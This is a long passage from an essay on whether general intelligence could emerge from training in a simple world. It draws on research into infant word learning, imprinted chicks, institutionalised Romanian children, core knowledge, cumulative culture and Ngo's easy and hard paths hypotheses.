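This arithmetic limits only how much the genome can specify piece by piece, and a short rule can produce a great deal of structure. A foal's genome doesn't list its neural connections either, yet the foal can stand within an hour or two of birth. Sixty megabytes can also hold a lot of rules. The program that defines a large neural network and its training usually takes up far less than one megabyte, so a child may start with much more useful design than any artificial agent.

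That program and the random initial settings correspond to the genome, and the trained network corresponds to the adult brain. The arithmetic therefore supports the half of premise 3 that concerns learning, which is that nearly everything an adult knows comes from experience. It doesn't show how much a good 60-megabyte starting point helps.

### Learning from one child's point of view

If childhood is the training run, computing power is no obstacle. The "lifetime anchor" in Cotra's report, as Epoch AI explains it, is the computation a brain does from birth to age 32. At 10¹⁵ calculations a second, that comes to 10²⁴, about a thousandth of a large 2026 training run. The scarce resource is data. Children hear perhaps 2 to 7 million words a year, so even an eighteen-year-old at the top of that range has heard fewer than 130 million, while language models learn from trillions.

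One way to test how much a child's experience can teach is to train a machine learning model on it. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this with recordings from a head-mounted camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The data consisted of 61 hours of video, or 600,000 still frames, and 37,500 transcribed utterances, covering about 1 per cent of the child's waking life. One network was trained on the frames and another on the words. Training made the two networks' representations of a frame and an utterance more similar if the two had occurred at the same moment, and less similar if they had not. The model had no built-in assumption that words name objects.

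Vong and colleagues then showed the model four frames and a word such as "ball", and it had to pick the matching frame. Guessing would score 25 per cent. Across 22 common words the model scored 61.6 per cent, and CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 66.7 per cent. When they trained the model on shuffled pairs of frames and utterances, it scored 26.7 per cent, so the original model had learned from what was said while things were in view.

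The model did much worse outside the child's home. On 64 kinds of object photographed against a white background, it scored 34.7 per cent, compared with 99.4 per cent for CLIP. It also connected the word "hand" with sand, because the child's family mostly talked about hands while the child was playing in sand. A toddler would probably soon correct that mistake because toddlers have hands of their own.

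The result might have depended on the child chosen, so Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, repeated the exercise with automatic transcripts for three children. On 41 words, models trained on each child's recordings scored 51, 49 and 43 per cent. The lowest-scoring model was trained on recordings of a child whose parents often talked to each other about things that were not in view. Using about three and a half times as much data from the first child as in the original study, recorded in the same house with the same toys, added very little, and accuracy on the 22 common words reached only 63.2 per cent.

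These models had an advantage over children because they went through the same recordings many times in shuffled order. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers has argued that this undermines any conclusion about children. In *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) played the recordings once, in the order the child had lived them. A standard model scored 27.5 per cent, close to chance. Their own system, BabyCL, reached 43.4 per cent, compared with 57.3 per cent for a model given up to 400 shuffled passes. However, BabyCL stored more than half of the stream and replayed parts of it during training, so its record of the child's experience was far more exact than anyone's memory of infancy.

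Learning about the physical world seems to need less help. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 children. The network was given one full frame and a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and had to predict the rest of the second frame. To pick out an object such as a cup, they altered a frame so that one small patch of the cup appeared to have moved, and took the cup to be all the parts the network predicted would move with that patch.

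With methods of this kind, Aw and colleagues got the network to pick the farther of two points correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. In short clips of hands pushing, lifting and supporting things, it predicted the outcome almost perfectly in most categories. A version trained on 132 hours of recordings from a single child did about as well on most tasks, even when it processed them only once and in order of the child's age. This is strong evidence that one child's ordinary experience contains enough information to learn a good deal about depth, motion and solid objects. The tests did not cover whether the network represents hidden objects as still existing, and it learned no words.

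All these models also depend on a child who was already intelligent. The child chose to look at the ball, pick it up and crawl after it, and the camera moved with the child. An agent in a new world would have to make those choices itself, and would make them badly at first.

### Chicks that see one object

Researchers cannot ethically raise a child in a bare room, but the psychologist Justin Wood's laboratory has run a similar experiment with chickens. Chicks can walk on their first day and need no parents, so researchers can control everything they see. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) describes the method, in which chicks hatch in darkness and then live alone for up to two weeks in a chamber whose walls are screens. One virtual object appears on the screens, and each chick imprints on it, becoming attached to it as it would to its mother.

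In one such experiment the object turned back and forth through only 60 degrees. The test then showed the chick its object from a new angle on one screen, and an unfamiliar object of the same size and colour from the familiar angles on another. This is a hard test, because turning an object can change its image more than swapping it for a different object does. A chick that had memorised pictures would have gone to the wrong screen. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) reports that the chicks recognised their object across large changes in its appearance. Wood and Wood (2015), in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, found that three still images of one object, 15 degrees apart, were enough to produce the same ability. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) lists other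 experiments in which chicks reared with one object could also separate objects from their backgrounds and keep track of them when hidden.

A very simple environment can be enough for a substantial ability to develop, but only if it includes the features that ability depends on. In three experiments in *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks recognised objects that had surfaces but failed with line drawings of the same objects, even when the object had turned through a full circle. An agent trained in a simulated world made of outlines might fail to learn object recognition for the same reason, however many outlines that world contained.

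It is still unclear how much of the chick's success comes from its genes. Its ancestors had been looking at objects for hundreds of millions of years, so it may have inherited some of the ability. But in the 2023 comparison, vision transformers, a general-purpose kind of network, learned to solve the same problem from the views a chick would have had in the chamber. The networks started with random settings, though their training method treated images seen close together in time as belonging together, which is a useful hint about how the world works.

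### When the environment is too poor

Chickens are good subjects because they need no parents, but that also makes them a poor guide to children. The best evidence on what children need comes from Romania, where Nicolae Ceaușescu's government had left large numbers of children in state institutions. The wards gave them food and shelter, but the days followed a rigid routine, and the few staff had little time to talk or play with each child.

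Charles Nelson, Charles Zeanah and Nathan Fox started the Bucharest Early Intervention Project in 2000. They chose 136 children between 6 and 31 months old who lived in institutions and had no obvious genetic or neurological disorder, and allocated half of them at random to foster families whom the project recruited, trained and paid. The other half received the usual care. Foster care hardly existed in Bucharest at the time, so the trial took away no place that a child would otherwise have had. The researchers also followed children from the same city who had always lived with their own families. In 2007 they reported these average scores, on scales where the ordinary average is 100:

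| Group | At 42 months (developmental test) | At 54 months (IQ test) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care, mostly in institutions | 77.1 | 73.3 |
| Foster care | 85.7 | 81.0 |
| Never in an institution | 103.4 | 109.3 |

Children were assigned to foster care at random, so the difference of about 8 points between the first two rows is an effect of foster care. The much larger gap to the third row may partly reflect differences in health, pregnancy and family background. Children placed earlier scored higher. At 42 months, those placed before 18 months averaged 94.4, and those placed after 30 months averaged 79.7. This comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers did not assign the placement ages at random.

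The children changed placements as they grew older, and many in the usual-care group left the institutions, which should have narrowed the difference. Among the 103 of the original 136 children tested at age 8, foster care still showed a benefit, especially for those who had stayed with their first foster family. At 18, sixteen years after allocation, the foster-care group still scored 9 points higher.

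An IQ score is not a direct measure of general intelligence, and the children in institutions did learn to talk and reason. Even so, the trial shows that human brains do not develop their full ability in every environment. The institutions had very few adults who responded when a baby cried, pointed or babbled, and a later analysis by the same project attributed part of the lasting gain to better caregiving and more secure attachment. A lack of visual variety was probably not the problem, since a ward contains more objects than Wood's chambers.

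Early human life was rich in social interaction. A forager's baby spent its days among people who carried it, talked to it and reacted to it. If that environment counts as simple under premise 2, then a simple environment can include other minds that respond to the learner, and under premise 4 a developer would have to supply them.

### What an infant knows at the start

The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has the best-known theory of what children bring to these experiences, and Chollet took his list of inborn expectations from it. In her account of "core knowledge", each kind of expectation belongs to a separate specialised system that evolved long before humans did. The object system leads infants to expect things to hold together, move along continuous paths and not pass through one another. Children later learn by combining what these systems supply, with a great deal of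 help from language.

In a classic 1983 experiment, Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod moving from side to side behind a block, with only its two ends visible. Once the babies lost interest, the experimenters took the block away. Babies then looked longer at two separate pieces than at one whole rod, apparently because they had seen the moving ends as parts of a single object and were surprised by the pieces.

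Four months is enough time to learn, though, and in 1990 Alan Slater and colleagues showed newborns a similar display. The newborns looked longer at the whole rod, as if they had seen only the visible pieces. Later work with a different kind of motion found that newborns could see the ends as connected. The ability may therefore be present at birth but limited by poor eyesight, or infants may learn it within weeks. Looking-time studies have not settled which.

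The opposite view is that a general learning method with enough experience is sufficient. Vong and colleagues' word-learning model supports this view, as does the network that learned to find a cup in head-camera video. But Aw and colleagues describe their position as "architectural nativism", in which the wiring plan, the learning method and the procedures for reading answers out of the network are innate and the knowledge is learned. When they trained the same kind of network with the hidden parts of the picture spread evenly over both frames, it did drastically worse at the same tests. People had chosen in advance how to hide parts of the picture, and that choice made most of the difference.

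Some researchers have gone back to building in the ability to separate a scene into objects. Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026), in *Objects Before Words*, observe that in a child's recordings the thing someone names is often out of view or hard to pick out from the clutter. Their system cuts each frame into candidate objects, follows each one across a short stretch of video, and matches spoken words to those objects instead of to whole frames. This is close to building one of Spelke's systems, the one for objects, into the learner by hand.

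For an agent that starts from random settings, the dispute is mainly about how much computation training would take. If Spelke is right, the agent lacks expectations that every human infant has, and even a thousand childhoods' worth of experience might not make up for their absence. The developer can write those expectations into the design or run an outer loop until it finds them. That search could take anywhere from the 10²⁴ calculations of a lifetime to the 10⁴¹ of evolution.

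If the learning side is right, the agent can learn these expectations easily, but only in a world where they hold true. Objects in that world must stay in one piece when they move, continue to exist when hidden behind other things, and show their different surfaces as they turn. An agent could master a game in which coloured tiles appear and vanish without learning anything a toddler knows about objects such as cups.

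Even a network with random initial settings has a design that somebody chose. Today's networks come from decades in which researchers tried thousands of arrangements and kept the ones that learned well. That search is also an outer loop, with engineers doing the selecting instead of predators and famine, and every agent trained "from scratch" inherits its results. If the search has already found what evolution stored in those 60 megabytes, a simple world might need to provide little more than the equivalent of a good childhood. Otherwise, the training run has to find the rest.

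## Cultural accumulation as an objection

The first main objection to the argument from early humans is that people became generally intelligent because of cumulative culture, and that neither their brains nor the savannah would have been enough. A forager's child grew up in a varied world with attentive adults, but also learned which roots to soak before eating them, how to fix a stone point to a shaft and how to speak a language with thousands of words. The adults had mostly not invented what they taught. It came from the group's culture, which had grown beyond anything one person could have invented. An agent trained from scratch inherits no such knowledge.

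### Content or thinking itself

The weaker version of the objection comes from Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich. In their 2011 paper "The cultural niche", they argued that nobody is clever enough to work out alone everything needed to survive in even one habitat, and that people spread across the planet because each generation could start from what the previous one knew. On this view, culture supplies the content that human intelligence works on.

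This version of the objection is compatible with Premise 1, because a brain can have the capacity to use knowledge it lacks. But it weakens the usual evidence for the premise, because inventions such as Hassabis's example of the 747 also depended on inherited metallurgy and mathematics. A developer who reproduced only the brain might get an agent that spent its whole existence rediscovering basic techniques such as making fire.

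The psychologist Cecilia Heyes defends a stronger version in her 2018 book *Cognitive Gadgets*. Pain explains in *Cognitive Archaeology Meets Cultural Evolutionary Psychology* that a gadget is a mechanism of thought that a child acquires by learning from other people. Heyes's model example is reading. Learning to read rewires the brain, but writing is only 5,000 to 6,000 years old, too recent for the ability to read to have evolved genetically. She argues that language, imitation, choosing whom to learn from and understanding other people's beliefs develop in the same way. In her account, genes contribute a "starter kit" of fairly ordinary social and attentional traits.

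If Heyes is right, the early environment produced general intelligence with the help of cultural accumulation, which a training run lacks, and premise 3 fails as it stands. Premise 1 also becomes harder to establish. Genetic evidence can show that people 100,000 years ago were born able to acquire the cognitive gadgets. But whether they had them depends on what their groups had developed by then, which we cannot determine from skulls or genomes.

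Reading shows that culture can build a mechanism of thought, but it may be a poor model for other such mechanisms. As Sterelny (2023) notes in *Niche Construction, Cumulative Culture, and the Social Transmission of Expertise*, literacy often takes years and considerable effort. Children in every society, however, learn to talk without lessons.

### Toddlers, apes and a pipe cleaner

If people's advantage over other apes lies in learning from one another, it should show up early in childhood and mainly in social tasks. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this in 2007 in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, giving the same problems to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The apes were 3 to 21 years old, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*. Some problems were physical,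 such as finding hidden food or judging which of two amounts was larger. Others were social, such as following a person's gaze or copying a solution.

The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical problems, but on the social ones the children were right about 74 per cent of the time, roughly twice as often as the apes. In one test, the children watched an experimenter open a tube with food inside and did the same, while the apes bit the tube and tried to break it.

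Herrmann and colleagues went further than their results allow when they concluded that humans do not simply have more general intelligence than apes. The children they tested were toddlers, while many of the apes were adults. Children's physical reasoning improves greatly after the age of two, and we cannot tell from the study how much of that improvement comes from teaching and how much from brain growth. The physical problems may also have been too easy to reveal differences between species. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, whose brains are much smaller than a chimpanzee's, and found that their results were largely similar to those of apes.

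Older children are also better at copying than at inventing. In *Making tools isn't child's play*, Beck, Apperly and colleagues (2011) put a small bucket at the bottom of a narrow tube. Children aged four to seven given a choice of tools picked a hook to lift it out. Children aged three to five given only a straight pipe cleaner consistently failed to bend it into a hook, though eight-year-olds did as well as adults. In a similar test, 2 of 24 four- and five-year-olds made the hook unaided, and another 19 made it after watching a demonstration.

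A captive New Caledonian crow named Betty had already solved a version of this problem with a piece of wire, which makes the children's failure look worse. But the children may not have known what a pipe cleaner can do. Karri Neldner offered three- to five-year-olds a pipe cleaner or a piece of rope and made it clear that the pipe cleaner's end could bend into a hook. More than 45 per cent then solved the problem, compared with under 10 per cent in earlier research (Medical Xpress, 2017).

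These experiments support the weaker version of the objection well, because young children rely heavily on other people's solutions and become much more inventive when given a little information. They support the stronger version less, because a child who bends the pipe cleaner as soon as she learns that it bends already had the necessary reasoning.

### What stranded explorers lacked

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich often cite European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed into the Canadian Arctic with two ships and more than 120 men. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and every man died. Inuit families hunted seals and raised children in the same region. Robert Burke and William Wills crossed Australia from south to north in 1860 and 1861, and both died on the way back beside a creek where the Yandruwandha people had plenty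 to eat. They had been eating mostly nardoo, a fern that destroys vitamin B1 in the body unless it is prepared properly. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

*Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* describes such stories as "compelling motivational narratives". They are memorable but weak as experiments. The explorers were ill, exhausted and far from home, and they had only months to learn what the local people had learned over a whole childhood. King's survival suggests that a European had the cognitive ability to cope once he had access to the local culture.

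Sterelny thinks the explorers' main problem was the amount they needed to know. An observant person could discover any single fact about the desert, but foragers often recognise hundreds of plant species, sometimes thousands, and know uses for many of them. Nobody has time to find all that out alone. Learning it from other people is much faster, and each thing learned makes the next one easier. For example, a group that has string for snares can also make nets, bags, bows and fitted clothes.

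Sterelny also distinguishes skills from recipes, which are fixed procedures that work even if the cook has no idea why. Manioc, a starchy root, contains compounds that release cyanide. People remove them by scraping, grating and washing the root, then letting the starch stand for days. A cook who guessed that a tedious step was pointless and skipped it might poison her family. Such recipes count against Deutsch's claim that nobody can copy a complex procedure without guessing what each step is for.

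Skills such as knapping flint and tracking animals cannot be reduced to a fixed procedure, because every lump of flint breaks differently, and tracks overlap, fade and look different in sand and mud. An expert tracker can read a combination of marks she has never seen before, which is a form of generalisation she could not have learned by imitation. So only people who were already very good learners could use the culture that foragers depended on, which fits premise 1 better than the objection suggests.

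### The Tasmanian dispute

If people depend on accumulated knowledge, a group that becomes too small or isolated to maintain that knowledge should lose some of it. Henrich argued in 2004 that this happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 people lived there, and they used about two dozen kinds of tool, far fewer than mainlanders used. Archaeological layers show that their ancestors had made bone tools and eaten fish but had stopped doing both several thousand years before Europeans came.

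Henrich explained the losses with a model of imperfect copying. Every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most fall short, but a few do better than their model by luck or insight, and the best of them becomes the next generation's model. The average change in skill per generation is:

change = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how far a typical learner falls short of the person they copy, β is how much learners' results vary, N is the number of learners and ln is the natural logarithm. If α is 7 and β is 1, skill in a group of 4,000 rises by about 1.9 units per generation, because with so many attempts somebody is likely to surpass the person they copy. In a group of 100 it falls by about 1.8. The break-even size is about 620 people. For a harder skill with α at 9, even 4,000 people are slightly too few. A shrinking population would therefore lose its most difficult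 techniques and keep the easy ones.

In 2016 the philosopher Krist Vaesen and three colleagues criticized both Henrich's model and the evidence for it. They objected that children in foraging societies learn many skills mostly from their parents, and that learners do not generally search a whole population for its best expert. If every learner in the model copies a parent instead, the average change becomes −α + 0.577β, which does not depend on the population size N. Vaesen and colleagues also found little sign in the archaeological and ethnographic record that larger populations had more complex tools. Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians stopped eating fish by choice, because seals and other fatty foods were a better use of their effort.

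Laboratory experiments offer some support for Henrich's general idea. Chains of people, each learning from the one before, make progressively better paper aeroplanes or baskets. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* reports that such improvement is more likely with teaching or language, and in larger or partly connected groups. But an afternoon's experiment with students is very different from several thousand years of life on an island, and the Tasmanian losses remain unexplained.

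Neither side claims that the Tasmanians became less intelligent. Their brains were like everyone else's, and they lived through cold winters for more than 10,000 years with a small set of tools. So the case supports the distinction between capacity and achievement whichever side is right. The dispute still matters to developers, because if Henrich is right, a simulated world with 50 agents could fail where one with 5,000 would succeed, even with identical agents and rules.

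### When tools became too complex to invent alone

Dating the start of cumulative culture helps to show whether early *Homo sapiens* ever lived without it. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the steps in making stone tools from the last 3.3 million years. Their sample covered 62 tool-making sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology*. To estimate what a maker could do without cumulative culture, Paige and Perreault looked at tools that apes and monkeys use, flakes made by people with no stone-working experience, and the results of striking stones at random. All of these took between one and six steps.

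| Age of tools | Steps |
|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years | 1 to 6 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years | 4 to 7 |
| Under 600,000 years | 5 to 18 |

Only the last group is clearly beyond what a single inexperienced maker could produce. Paige and Perreault concluded that people and their relatives relied on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago, which is roughly twice as old as the earliest *Homo sapiens* fossils. The true date could be earlier, because wood, hide and fibre rarely survive. Counting steps also doesn't measure how hard each step is.

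Work on the simplest stone tools suggests that culture was not the only difference between people and other apes. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* (2022) reports that untrained people rediscovered early ways of striking sharp flakes on their own. In *Naïve, unenculturated chimpanzees fail to make and use flaked stone tools* (2021), Bandini, Motes-Rodrigo and colleagues tested eleven chimpanzees, and none made or used a flake. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the human volunteers had grown up with knives and scissors and knew that sharp edges are useful.

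If cumulative culture began about 600,000 years ago, as Paige and Perreault estimate, nobody has ever observed what a *Homo sapiens* brain does without it. Foragers 100,000 years ago had already inherited half a million years of cumulative culture, so evidence that they were generally intelligent is evidence about their brains and culture together.

### Culture in other animals

Until about a decade ago, many researchers thought that only human culture accumulates. Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, compared human culture with animal cultures and other ways parents influence offspring, and concluded that accumulation is fairly common. In ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), Morgan gives the example of leafcutter ants. A young queen starts a new colony with a mouthful of her mother's fungus, and after millions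 of years the ants' fungus is genetically different from the wild kind. Humpback whale songs also spread between groups and become more complex.

Bighorn sheep that people had moved to unfamiliar mountains did not migrate at first. Over several generations, their herds travelled farther and got better at reaching fresh grass on time (*The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*, 2025).

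Morgan and Feldman think human culture is special because it is open-ended. Other animals' cultures accumulate for a while and then stop, whereas human culture keeps accumulating. Morgan thinks this is because of how people plan. To make porridge for his sons, he has to fetch the pots, measure the ingredients, cook and serve. Each of these is a goal with its own steps, and other animals may be unable to imagine such long, nested sequences.

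This explanation is still a hypothesis, but it reverses the objection. If culture became open-ended because individuals could hold elaborate plans in mind, then a general ability came first and culture amplified it. A developer would then have to produce that ability before a simulated culture could become open-ended.

*Culture is critical in driving orangutan diet development past individual potentials* (Howard-Spink, Tennie and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that an ape depends on culture. Wild orangutans on Sumatra eat around 250 kinds of food, and the young have to know most of them by about age eight, when they leave their mothers. Howard-Spink and colleagues could not separate young orangutans from their mothers, so they built a simulation from 12 years of field observations. Each simulated orangutan visited about 27 feeding places a day until it was 15. At each one it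 might explore an unfamiliar food, and it was more likely to do so when close to another orangutan or after watching one eat.

They ran the simulation 250 times under each of three conditions and counted how many of the young learned at least 223 foods:

- With all forms of social learning, 78.4 per cent did.
- Without close watching, 1.6 per cent did.
- Without close watching or feeding near others, none did, although each had passed about 148,000 feeding places.

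The simulated orangutans did not explore more when hungry, as real ones might, so the simulation may exaggerate how much they need company. Even so, it gives good reason to think that orangutans, which nobody would call generally intelligent, have a body of knowledge too large for one individual to learn alone. Culture of this kind is therefore not enough by itself to produce general intelligence. The human and orangutan lineages split 13 to 15 million years ago, and Howard-Spink and colleagues suggest that their last common ancestor may already have depended on such culture.

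### A child alone on an island

The psychologist Michael Tomasello, who worked on the 2007 comparison of toddlers and apes, has proposed a thought experiment in which a child grows up alone on a desert island, kept alive by magic. He supposes that as an adult this person would think much like other great apes, perhaps with a few small advantages. His reason, according to *The SocialAI school*, is that inherited culture becomes the core of a person's cognition. Language, for instance, shapes how people categorise the world and lets them learn by instruction.

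The lone child would certainly lack language. Some evidence suggests that she would also lack exact numbers. In Nicaragua, some deaf adults have never learned a sign language and communicate with their hearing families through gestures of their own. A 2011 study led by Elizabet Spaepen found that such adults, who had jobs and handled money, could not reliably match sets of more than three objects. But the island child would still have a human brain, and Tomasello's prediction concerns what she would achieve. If rescuers found her at the age of six and sent her to school, she might learn algebra, and no young chimpanzee would. By the definition of capacity, she would have been more intelligent than an ape all along. (If they found her at thirty it might be too late, since people who first meet a language as adults rarely master it.)

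With a hundred children on the island, the result would probably be very different. Deaf children in Nicaragua had little contact with one another until schools in Managua began to bring them together in the late 1970s. The teachers concentrated on spoken Spanish, but the children turned their private gestures into a shared sign language, and younger pupils who learned it from older ones made it more systematic within a few years. The children had no model to copy, so a group can create at least one of Heyes's gadgets quickly.

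Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas used the same community to test another gadget, the understanding that other people can hold false beliefs. In 2009 they reported that the older signers, by then adults, did worse on such tests than younger signers, whose version of the language had more words for knowing and thinking. When tested again two years after the first tests, the older signers had learned more of these words and did better. This is some of the best evidence for the stronger version of the objection, because a mental ability seems to have developed after people acquired a cultural tool. It also shows that learners can create such a tool themselves. But the Nicaraguan children lived among people who talked, traded and wrote, and they knew that communication was possible.

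A hundred generations, or about 2,500 years, would give the islanders time to accumulate more than a language. Henrich's formula suggests that a population that stayed at a hundred could improve easy skills but would lose hard ones. Knowledge also takes more time and effort to learn as it grows, which *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* identifies as a limit on accumulation. An islander who mastered everything the elders knew might have little time left to add to it.

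Winters and Charbonneau (2026), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution*, offer a more general reason for doubt. Their model represents a society's culture as a string of 0s and 1s, and its needs, problems and goals as another string. The more closely the two strings match, the more the society produces:

resources = (length of problem string × match) − (length of culture string × (1 − match))

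Suppose a society's problems are the string 1010. If its culture is 1011, three of the four digits agree, so the match is 0.75 and the society gets 4 × 0.75 − 4 × 0.25 = 2 units of resources. If its culture is 0000, the match is 0.5 and it gets nothing. The society uses its resources to lengthen, shorten or alter either string. Some changes are kept at random and others only if they improve the match. A society that runs out of resources collapses.

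About 98 per cent of the simulated societies collapsed. Those whose changes were mostly random could not keep their culture matched to their problems. When nearly every change had to be an improvement, societies often got stuck with very short strings. Open-ended growth appeared only when culture and problems shaped each other, with strong selection and a little randomness. The simulations covered many settings that no real society would have, so the 98 per cent is not a forecast. But the model suggests that a designer can't just supply a fixed list of problems, because the islanders would have to keep finding new ones as their culture grew.

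Chimpanzees show that living in groups for a long time is not enough to produce better tools. They have been cracking nuts with stone hammers for more than 4,000 years, well over a hundred of their generations, and they still use stone hammers. The human islanders' brains would therefore explain a good part of whatever they achieved.

### Putting the population inside the world

The obvious reply to the objection is that early humans' ancestors had no cumulative culture and developed it without an outside teacher. A developer who copies their environment should therefore also include a population of agents and let them build their own culture.

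Premise 3 does not overlook culture, because a training run lacks culture only if it has a single learner or erases everything when each learner's life ends. But this reply makes premise 4 more demanding. The simulated world must now contain enough agents, over enough generations, with copying faithful enough to keep improvements. Migliano and Vinicius (2022) argue in *The origins of human cumulative culture* that human foragers could accumulate skills because of their unusual social life, in which unrelated families shared camps and often moved between them. A thousand agents on a grid might not develop a similar social life.

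The population also changes what "simple" means. According to the Flowers team's *An ecological approach to Artificial Intelligence*, new skills alter an environment and so create a need for further skills. A child born after a thousand generations would grow up among nets, songs and marriage rules that the developer never programmed. Premise 2 is compatible with this if "simple" means that the rules are short, since the rules stay the same while the culture grows, but not if "simple" describes what the child has to deal with.

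### Speed or capacity

Another reply is that people had the capacity for their later achievements from the start, and culture explains how quickly they achieved them. The essay *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution, even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns is passed on. On this account, culture took people from stone points to aircraft in a very short time by evolutionary standards, while the brain hardly changed.

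The reply works well against Boyd, Richerson and Henrich's version of the objection, and it fits the evidence from Tasmania. It works less well against Heyes. If learning to talk, count and reason about beliefs builds the thinking abilities themselves, then a newborn brain only has the capacity to become generally intelligent within a culture. The newborn would still count as generally intelligent, because capacity is defined by what a mind could learn "given the right experience", and that experience would include a culture. But a world without culture would not produce a generally intelligent adult.

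Speed also matters for the claim about cost. If a lone agent needed 100,000 times as much experience as an agent with a culture to reach the same ability, training in a simple world could work in principle but still cost far more than training on human text, which gives a model much of human culture from the start.

### Long lives and large brains

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubts that artificial agents would need culture for the reasons people did. Shah was commenting on an argument that drew on the cultural brain hypothesis of Muthukrishna and colleagues. In that hypothesis, bigger brains need disproportionately more energy and lives are short, so it is better to spread discovery over many people who then copy one another. Shah thinks neither condition applies to AI, because the cost of a larger model grows roughly in proportion to its size and a model does not have to age and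 die.

To illustrate the argument, suppose that a group needs 100 pieces of knowledge and that discovering each one takes one unit of brain. If the resources a brain needs equal the square of its size, a single brain that discovers everything needs 100² = 10,000. Alternatively, a hundred small brains could each use one unit to discover one piece and two more to copy the rest. Each would need 3² = 9, so the group would need 900. If resources are instead proportional to size, the single large brain needs 100 and the hundred small ones need 300. Culture therefore cuts the resources needed by 91% in the first case but triples them in the second.

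An artificial agent also does not need sleep, and a developer can copy everything it has learned onto a new machine in minutes, whereas a human expert has to teach each apprentice for years. So the limits that made culture indispensable to people are at least much looser for AI.

The assumption that computation grows in proportion to model size may not hold for training. Running a model twice as large takes about twice the computation, but training it usually takes more than that, because a larger model also needs more data to make good use of its size. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that a language model's size and its training data should grow in roughly equal proportion. Doubling both multiplies the training computation by about four, the same squared growth that favoured small brains in the example. An agent trained in a simple world might follow a different rule, but nobody has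 established one under which training computation reliably grows in proportion to size.

Shah's comparison also treats knowledge as a fixed list of things to discover. In Winters and Charbonneau's model, the list grows because a society's solutions create new problems. A single agent with no rivals or neighbours might have no reason to look for new problems. Different people also try different things. The Flowers team found that groups of artificial agents explored fewer possibilities and settled on mediocre approaches when every member shared its experience with all the others. One giant learner might do the same.

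Shah did expect AI systems to use social learning in practice, for example by pretraining on text, because it lets them draw on what humans already know. An agent trained from scratch does not have this source of knowledge. It might live long enough to collect as many facts as a whole culture, but people developed language and number words to use with one another, and an agent with nobody to talk to may never need to invent them.

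## What a single success can prove

As far as anyone knows, the mixture of climate, childhood and culture that made people generally intelligent did so only once. One case is enough for Clune's existence proof, but the selection effect makes it much weaker evidence about whether ordinary training in a simple world is likely to work.

### Easy and hard paths

Richard Ngo separated two questions about any training environment. The first is how much better a generally intelligent agent does there than a specialised one. The second is whether gradual training leads to general intelligence, which depends on whether small changes in that direction usually improve the agent's score. According to the easy paths hypothesis, many environments both reward general intelligence heavily and lead to it step by step. According to the hard paths hypothesis, such environments are rare, and most leave agents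 stuck with narrow skills.

Suppose an agent in a foraging game can earn 60 points a day by walking a memorised route. An agent that understands the seasons and predicts what its rivals will do earns 100. An agent halfway there spends time on predictions that are still mostly wrong and earns 45. General ability earns the most, but a training method that makes only small improvements will never leave the memorised route. So the hard paths hypothesis could be true even if general intelligence were the best strategy in every environment.

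Ngo's main evidence for hard paths was the history of AI. Researchers once treated mastery of chess as a hallmark of intelligence, but the programs that mastered it could do nothing else. The same happened with Go and with StarCraft, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time. Ngo concluded that neural networks become good at exactly what they get feedback on, and that developers have no principled way to give feedback on tasks outside the training set. But none of these games keeps producing new kinds of task, so their history is weaker evidence about open-ended environments.

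One critic replied that environments were not holding the field back, since the lack of a good Go simulator had never stopped anyone from solving Go. Ngo answered that the comparison should be with environments nobody had built yet, which might have brought general intelligence much closer.

Then GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, showed considerable generality after training only to predict text. Rohin Shah said this made him think that designing the environment might not be so hard, and Ngo agreed that the environment seemed to matter less than he had thought. Ngo still suspected that training on text alone would not lead to general reasoning. Later language models, usually also trained with reinforcement learning, reason far better than GPT-3, which supports the change of mind. However, GPT-3's environment was human writing, so its success makes it more plausible that training on human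 writing is an easy path to general intelligence, but is little evidence that an agent trained from scratch would get there.

Ngo also proposed a thought experiment in which an animal species is given as many neurons as a human, in a brain that keeps its present size and weight and needs no energy to run. The species' body stays fixed while its brain evolves for a hundred million years with no humans around. If easy paths to general intelligence are common, many such species should become generally intelligent. Ngo expected that most would gain some useful narrow abilities but never reach advanced mathematics or scientific laws. Some species are too solitary for communication to matter much, and others would soon exploit their neighbours so well that extra intelligence brought no further benefit.

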